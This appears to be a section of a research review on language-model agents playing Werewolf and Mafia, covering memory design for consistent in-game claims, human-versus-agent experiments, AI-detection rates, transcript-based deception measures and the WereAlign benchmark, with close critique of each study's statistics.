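*Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* describes an agent for the 2024 contest. At the end of each day, a language model summarizes what every player claimed (including any check results), whom each player suspects and why, and any conflicting statements. This summary replaces the full conversation in the next day's prompt. That saves money and removes greetings and repetition, but the agent can't recover any detail the summary leaves out.

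The agent also plays a character, with a short description and sample sentences to keep its tone steady. The team tied these characters to roles. Villagers and the Seer speak as the king of a fictional country, the werewolf as a cheerful 17-year-old footballer, and the betrayer as a lonely schoolboy who stammers. In the printed game, three players therefore speak as the king. Anyone who knew the scheme could identify the werewolf from his first greeting, so the characters may reveal roles to opponents who have met the agent before.

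The evidence that the method works is one printed game in which copies of the agent played every role. The betrayer poses as the Seer and accuses the real Seer of being the werewolf. The village exiles her, and the game continues. Exiling the only werewolf would have ended the game, so the betrayer's check must have been false. Yet on the second day a villager greets him as the Seer and asks for his new result. The paper cites this greeting as proof that the summary preserved important information. The summary did preserve the claim, as Player 5's did, but the villager failed to see that the claim had become impossible.

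The betrayer then confesses and the werewolf reveals himself, so that together they can outvote the villager. But the betrayer still announces that he is voting for the villager because he suspects the villager of being a werewolf. This slip may have happened because a weaker model, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote the voting announcements, while gpt-4-turbo wrote nearly everything else.

In Tanaka and colleagues' 2026 agent, the one that decides when to speak by rating its own thoughts, memory works differently. The agent still writes a summary each day, but it also stores every private thought together with the message that prompted it. When a new message arrives, the program looks for old thoughts that began with something similar and ranks them by

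similarity × weight × λ^age

where λ is a decay constant that makes older thoughts count for less. The program compares the new message with the earlier message, not with the thought itself. A question about yesterday's check should therefore bring back what the agent was thinking when somebody last asked about it.

For a betrayer, the program adds a reminder to pose as the Seer and gives it a weight of one million, so the agent almost always retrieves it. The reminder contains only the strategy, so the invented results have to remain in the log or the summary. Before speaking, the agent also rates each idea partly on whether it would contradict something it has already said.

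The new memory seems to have worked as intended in the printed game where George is the accused werewolf. When the others press him on the second day about Mei's claim to have found him guilty, the program retrieves his earlier thoughts about how little evidence she had given, and he continues the same defence.

The viewers' ratings showed no significant advantage for this agent, but they are little help in judging its memory. Nobody counted contradictions, and the closest measure was the flow of the discussion as a whole, on which this agent averaged 4.5 out of 7 and the simpler one 4.2.

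Better recall would solve only part of the problem. Player 5 can remember calling Player 2 innocent and still have no answer once the moderator reveals that Player 2 was a werewolf. To avoid this, he has to consider on the first day which of his possible lies a later event could disprove. Wu and colleagues' agent came closest to this kind of check by comparing each draft speech with a plan, but the plan covered only the current speech.

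### How long the games last

Most of these games end before a lie has to last very long.

| Game | Players | Length |
|---|---|---|
| AIWolfDial, small game | 5 | At most 2 days |
| Foaster | 6 | Usually 1 to 3 days |
| WOLF | 8 | 2.6 votes on average |
| AIWolfDial, large game | 9 | At most 4 days if every night kill succeeds |
| Cui and colleagues | 12 | At most 8 days |

In the five-player contest game, the betrayer, who is the main liar, has to maintain his false Seer claim for only one day. If he survives to the second day, only he, the werewolf and one opponent are left, and both of the agents described above then have him confess.

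The 12-player games could provide evidence about longer lies because they can last eight days, after which the werewolves win if any of them is still alive. But Cui and colleagues grouped everything from the third round onward together and did not track individual claims. A false Seer who survived until the sixth day would have had to invent six results consistent with one another and with every exile so far. The study doesn't show how often that happened or how often the results conflicted.

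Long games also make it harder for the program to keep a full record of what players said. When Kaggle's program shortens an overlong log, a first-day claim could disappear just as it becomes possible to disprove. There seems to be no evidence about whether models can keep a lie consistent in games of more than eight days. Cui's team has released the raw logs of its 150 games, so other researchers could at least count how often a false Seer's later reports contradict his earlier ones.

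## Comparisons with human players and human game records

An agent that fools other language models as a werewolf may not fool people, and few of the games described so far included people. Researchers have compared agents with humans in two ways. Some have them play together, so that people can question the agent, ignore it or vote it out, but such games are slow and therefore few. Others use records of games between people. They can test any number of models on the same records, but the recorded players can't respond to what an agent does.

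### One agent among six people

The largest of the shared-table experiments had 160 participants. Zelai Xu and colleagues used it to test their agent, which chooses among moves proposed by gpt-3.5-turbo. They required participants to be over 18 and fluent in English, but did not require experience with the game.

The paper's main text says that each person played 10 games, but according to its appendix only 20 people did, each with six copies of the agent. The other 140 formed 20 groups of seven, and each group played 30 games. In 10 of these the agent replaced one person, in 10 a prompted agent without the learned policy did, and in 10 all seven players were human. Each group member therefore played about 27 games.

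These are the results for a player who joined six people. The reported uncertainty, in percentage points, is in brackets. The village-side and werewolf figures each come from 100 games.

| Seventh player | Village side | Werewolf | "Overall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | 29% (6) | 54% (8) | 42% (7) |
| Agent with the learned policy | 36% (5) | 67% (6) | 52% (6) |
| Human | 38% (7) | 66% (8) | 52% (8) |

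The "overall" column gives the two sides equal weight, but five of the seven seats are on the village side. At these win rates, an agent assigned roles at random would win 5/7 × 36% + 2/7 × 67%, or about 45% of games, and a human would win 46%.

Equal weighting does provide a useful baseline: when all seven players are human, the average person's two win rates must average exactly 50%, because one side wins and the other loses. The human rates in the table add up to 104% rather than 100%, presumably because they come from two different sets of 100 games. In the two sets combined, the village side won 38 + 34 = 72 of 200 games, or 36%, the same as the agent's rate.

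The agent's two rates average 51.5%, with a 95% margin of about 7 points. It could have been anywhere from 5 points worse than the average participant to 8 points better. The prompted agent averaged 41.5%, which is too far below 50% to be easily explained by luck, so the learned policy seems to have closed a real gap with the average participant. But because six other players also affect the result, people of quite different skill can have similar win rates.

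The participants knew which player was the agent, so the experiment didn't test whether it could pass as a person. Knowing this may also have led them to discount its arguments or be slow to suspect it of lying. The team made the agent a werewolf in half of its games, whereas a random deal would do so two times in seven. Anyone who noticed had a good reason to vote against it when in doubt.

Humans who each played with six copies of the agent won 28% of games on the village side and 67% as a werewolf. When a seventh copy took the human's place, it won 30% and 70%. Zelai Xu's team describes the agent as doing better than the humans, but differences of 2 and 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The agent had also trained with copies of itself, while each person had only 10 games to get used to them.

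### Experienced players

Ye and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on expert games and then on labelled moves. They recruited stronger opponents for it, 14 participants who had each played at least 1,000 games of Werewolf.

In 20 of the games, the model played every seat on one side and people played every seat on the other. It won five of 10 games as the village side and seven of 10 as the werewolves. Ye's team concludes from this 60% win rate that the model is on a par with high-level human players. However, a model exactly as good as its opponents would win at least 12 of 20 games about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 39% to 78%, so the results are consistent with a model that usually loses to experts or one that usually beats them. If the true win rate were 60%, a test of about 96 games would have only a 50% chance of distinguishing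 it from an even match.

With so few games, people also had little chance to learn the model's habits, such as its tendency to save the first night's victim when playing the Witch. Regular opponents might exploit that in every game.

In another 30 games, between two and seven people played with several models. The trained model won 61.8% of its games, compared with an average of 54% for the people, and ranked fourth among all the players. The reported standard error of 8.3 points fits 21 wins in 34 appearances, so the model must sometimes have held more than one seat. Its lead over the average person is smaller than that standard error. Its rank is also weak evidence of relative skill, because most of the other players had even fewer games.

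### Who is the machine?

The human players in these games did not know beforehand that models would take part. Each had to label every other player as human or AI. They labelled GPT-4o as AI 76.6% of the time, an agent modelled on Wu's system 76.1%, the model trained only to imitate experts 53.0%, and the fully trained model 48.9%.

Ye and colleagues describe 48.9% as below random chance and conclude that the model passed a form of Turing test. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time, and a shortfall of 1.1 points is too small to matter. If everyone followed the instructions, the figure is based on more than 400 judgements, but only 14 people made them, and they often judged the same conversation.

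A coin toss is also the wrong baseline, because people may not guess "human" and "AI" equally often. If they labelled 20% of the real humans as AI, they could partly tell the model from humans, since they labelled it AI more than twice as often. If they labelled 49% of the humans as AI, they couldn't tell the two apart at all. The table of detection rates has no figure for humans, so it doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth.

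The comparison between models doesn't depend on that baseline and is much more convincing. People recognised GPT-4o far more often than either model trained on expert speech. This fits the result for the GLM-3 agents, which students recognised easily. The recognition rate was already down to 53.0% with imitation alone, and the further fall to 48.9% could be chance.

In the Mafia games that Eckhaus and colleagues ran in a group chat, everyone knew that one player was an AI but not which one. After each game the participants named their suspect, and 59.6% were right. That is about four times the 15% expected from random guessing, since the games averaged 7.86 players and each person was choosing among about seven others. Eckhaus's team nonetheless takes the result as a sign that people struggled to detect the agent.

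Guessing would achieve 50% in Ye's test and 15% in Eckhaus's, so their results of 48.9% and 59.6% are not directly comparable. The agent's messages in Eckhaus's test were also more than twice as long as the participants', which gave them an easy clue. Participants played 2.25 games each on average and could have learned to recognise the agent's style, even though all the names changed between games.

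Participants rated the agent from 1 to 5 after learning which player it was. It averaged 2.6 for similarity to a human, 3.0 for the relevance of its messages and 3.2 for their timing. Knowing the agent's identity may have lowered these scores, since messages can easily seem robotic in hindsight.

Eckhaus's team also reports that the agent won about as often as people did, both as a mafia member (the equivalent of a werewolf) and as an innocent player. There were only 21 games, so the agent would have been a mafia member in about five of them if it drew its role at random. The games had no Seer or Doctor, so the agent never had to make or judge a role claim about a night-time check.

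### Voting in someone else's game

Using recorded games avoids the shortage of data. Ye and colleagues set aside 51 games played by their experts. They told models what had happened and what everyone had said, then had them vote in the experts' place. The first column of the table below covers 484 votes by the village side, and the second covers 5,130 guesses about which side a player was on.

| Voter | Votes that name a werewolf | Correct guesses of a player's side |
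|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.4% | 75.2% |
| Imitation only, 72 billion parameters | 71.1% | 79.3% |
| Fully trained, 72 billion parameters | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| Human experts | 76.7% | 76.1% |

In voting, the experts beat the fully trained model by 14 votes out of 484. This could be chance, although people also did best in Wu's similar test. The trained models guessed players' sides slightly better than the experts did.

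In this test, the experts asked the questions, made the claims and drew out the contradictions, so the model only had to interpret them. The test is good evidence of the model's judgement but no evidence of how well it speaks, because a player who reads a discussion well may still ask poor questions or fail to persuade anyone.

### Finding the werewolves in a transcript

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, tried to measure deception from game records. They had GPT-4o agents play 35 games of Mafia, each with ten players, two of them mafia, and no special roles. The agents could post at any time, as in Eckhaus's games. For comparison, the team used 28 of the 44 human games in an older collection, leaving out 16 in which people had failed to vote or had technical problems. The human players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks.

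A second model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript up to a certain day and named the two players it thought were the mafia. The team removed the announcements of exiled players' roles, which would have given the answer away. It scored the guesses in two ways:

- **Single-match accuracy** is the share of transcripts in which at least one of the two named players is a mafia member.
- **Exact-match accuracy** is the share in which both are.

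| Transcript up to | Single match: agents | Single match: humans | Exact match: agents | Exact match: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% | 0% | 11% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% | 9% | 11% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% | 13% | 17% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% | 22% | 13% |
| All transcripts | 52.3% | 58.6% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people, because the detector found the mafia less often in the agents' games. The evidence for any difference is weak. The overall single-match gap is 6.3 points, and its standard error would be about 7 points even if every transcript were a separate game. But the 111 agent transcripts come from only 35 games, cut off at different days, and the 87 human transcripts come from 28. Kao and colleagues call the result consistent across days, but the agents were easier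 to catch on both measures by day 4, which only nine agent games and eight human games reached. The human games also had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. Subtracting the random baselines reduces the single-match gap to less than 4 points.

Even a larger and more reliable gap wouldn't show who lies better, because the detector looks for differences between the mafia and everyone else. If all ten players write the same vague suspicions, the mafia will be hard to find even if nobody believes what they say. In one printed example, the detector labels an innocent agent named Ronny as mafia, partly because he keeps hinting that others are steering the conversation, which it treats as typical of the mafia. Kao's team attributes the mistake to the mafia agents' skill at acting like innocent players, but an innocent agent acting like the mafia could equally have caused it.

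The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. An agent game has 269 messages averaging 110 words, or about 29,500 words in total. A human game has 73 messages averaging 6 words, or about 430 words. The detector therefore had nearly 70 times as much text to search in an agent game. Kao's team argues that the length can't have overwhelmed the detector, because accuracy rose as they added more days. But transcripts that cover more days also contain more votes and deaths. The mafia never kill their own, so in a ten-player game a reader who only ruled out the players killed at night would raise the single-match rate from 38% on the first day to 52% by the fourth.

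A fairer test of lying would give agents and people similar listeners. Researchers could seat either an agent or a person as a mafia member in a group of people and compare how often the groups exiled each kind of player.

### Matching a winner's choice

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of much better players. Its dataset, WereBench, covers more than 80 games from the televised Werewolf show *Panda Kill*, with 48 players and 15 sets of rules. The team reports 32.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) of speech in just over 100 hours of video, which can't be right because people would have had to speak about 90 tokens every second.

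The team's test, WereAlign, has two parts. For the first, annotators marked decisive moments involving a game's most valuable player (MVP). The test gives a model the public record up to one of these moments and a nine-option question, so a random guess would be right 11% of the time. The questions cover five skills. The second part compares the model's vote with the vote of the winning side's MVP. It also checks the model's guesses about who is on the opposing side against the true roles.

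| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role inference | 62% | 52% | 52% | 28% | 44% |
| Strategic judgement | 77% | 68% | 66% | 38% | 59% |
| Deception reasoning | 70% | 54% | 53% | 23% | 46% |
| Persuasive statements | 88% | 78% | 80% | 35% | 62% |
| Counterfactual trade-offs | 64% | 56% | 52% | 34% | 45% |
| Same vote as the MVP | 73% | 64% | 62% | 36% | 55% |
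| Identifying opponents | 56% | 43% | 62% | 50% | 49% |

Song and colleagues emphasise the models' weakness in deception and counterfactual reasoning, but the models scored just as low on average at inferring roles. They also describe GPT-5 nano as close to random, although its 32% average over the five skills is nearly three times the rate expected from guessing.

Some of the skill names are misleading. Under the instructions for writing the questions, "persuasive statements" tests whether a model can recognise the motive behind something a player said, and "counterfactual trade-off" tests whether it can pick the event that actually followed from an action in the game. Gemini's 88% on "persuasive statements" is therefore a sign that it understands why people say things, not that it can persuade them, since the test has no listener to persuade.

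Questions about roles have a factual answer, since a player either is the Seer or isn't. For questions about strategic judgement, the correct answer is whatever the human player did next, so a different choice isn't necessarily worse. In one published question, Player 7 is a werewolf under rules that let a werewolf reveal himself and end the day at once. In the answer marked correct, he hints that his partner should do this and publicly points out the two remaining special roles as targets. In one of the answers marked wrong, he openly demands that his partner do it and uses an earlier werewolf's exit to frame the Seer. The team gives good reasons for the first plan, but nobody played out the second.

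The MVPs mostly come from winning teams, and winners make mistakes that their teammates make up for. The television players could also see one another's faces and hear their voices, while the models had only text. As Song's team describes the test, models see only public information, so a model may be expected to match a Seer's vote without knowing what the Seer learned overnight.

Song's results include no human scores, so they don't show whether any model is above or below human level. Having other experienced players answer the same questions would show how much it matters when a model's choice differs from the MVP's. Gemini's five-skill average of 72% would be close to human agreement if those players agreed with the MVP 75% of the time, but far below it if they agreed 95% of the time.

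Gemini's lead may also be due to its role in writing the questions. Song's team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the questions and the wrong answers, which people then checked, and it may have found its own wrong answers easier to rule out. It scored almost 11 points above the next model on those questions, but came second at matching the MVP's vote and only fifth at identifying opponents, two tasks whose answers it had no part in writing.

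The team also tested whether models are too easily swayed by how people talk. It rewrote the speeches as neutral summaries, removing commands such as calls to vote for a certain player. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 then scored about 7% higher in relative terms on the vote and opponent measures, but about 5% lower on the five skills. Forceful speech may push these models towards the wrong vote but also contain clues about the speaker. However, the voting gains are only about 3 percentage points, and two of the other four models gained only about 1%.

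### What "human-level" has meant

Zelai Xu's and Ye's teams both say their agents perform at human level, and Eckhaus's team says its agent is on a par with people. These claims refer to different people and different games. The last column below gives the approximate 95% margin on the agent's win rate over both sides. The agent could differ from the human standard by roughly that much without the difference showing in the experiment.

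| Experiment | People | Special roles | Games with the agent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, six people and one agent | Adults fluent in English | Seer, Doctor | 200 | 7 points |
| Ye and colleagues, people against the model | Players with 1,000 or more games | Seer, Witch, Guard | 20 | 20 points |
| Ye and colleagues, mixed teams | The same players | Seer, Witch, Guard | At most 30 | 16 points |
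| Eckhaus and colleagues | Fluent English speakers | None | 21 | 21 points |

The most precise comparison is with people who may never have played Werewolf, while the comparison with experts is among the least precise. Wenwen He's 20 games, each with one person and seven models, are too few to reduce the margin of error much.

All the agents communicated in writing, so they did not have to control their voice or expression as a werewolf does in person. The human players also lost cues they normally rely on. A person who is good at reading faces may be only average in a text chat, so an agent can match that person's win rate more easily there than in a face-to-face game.

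The agents in these games ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, all released in 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show how a frontier model from 2026 would do against the same people.
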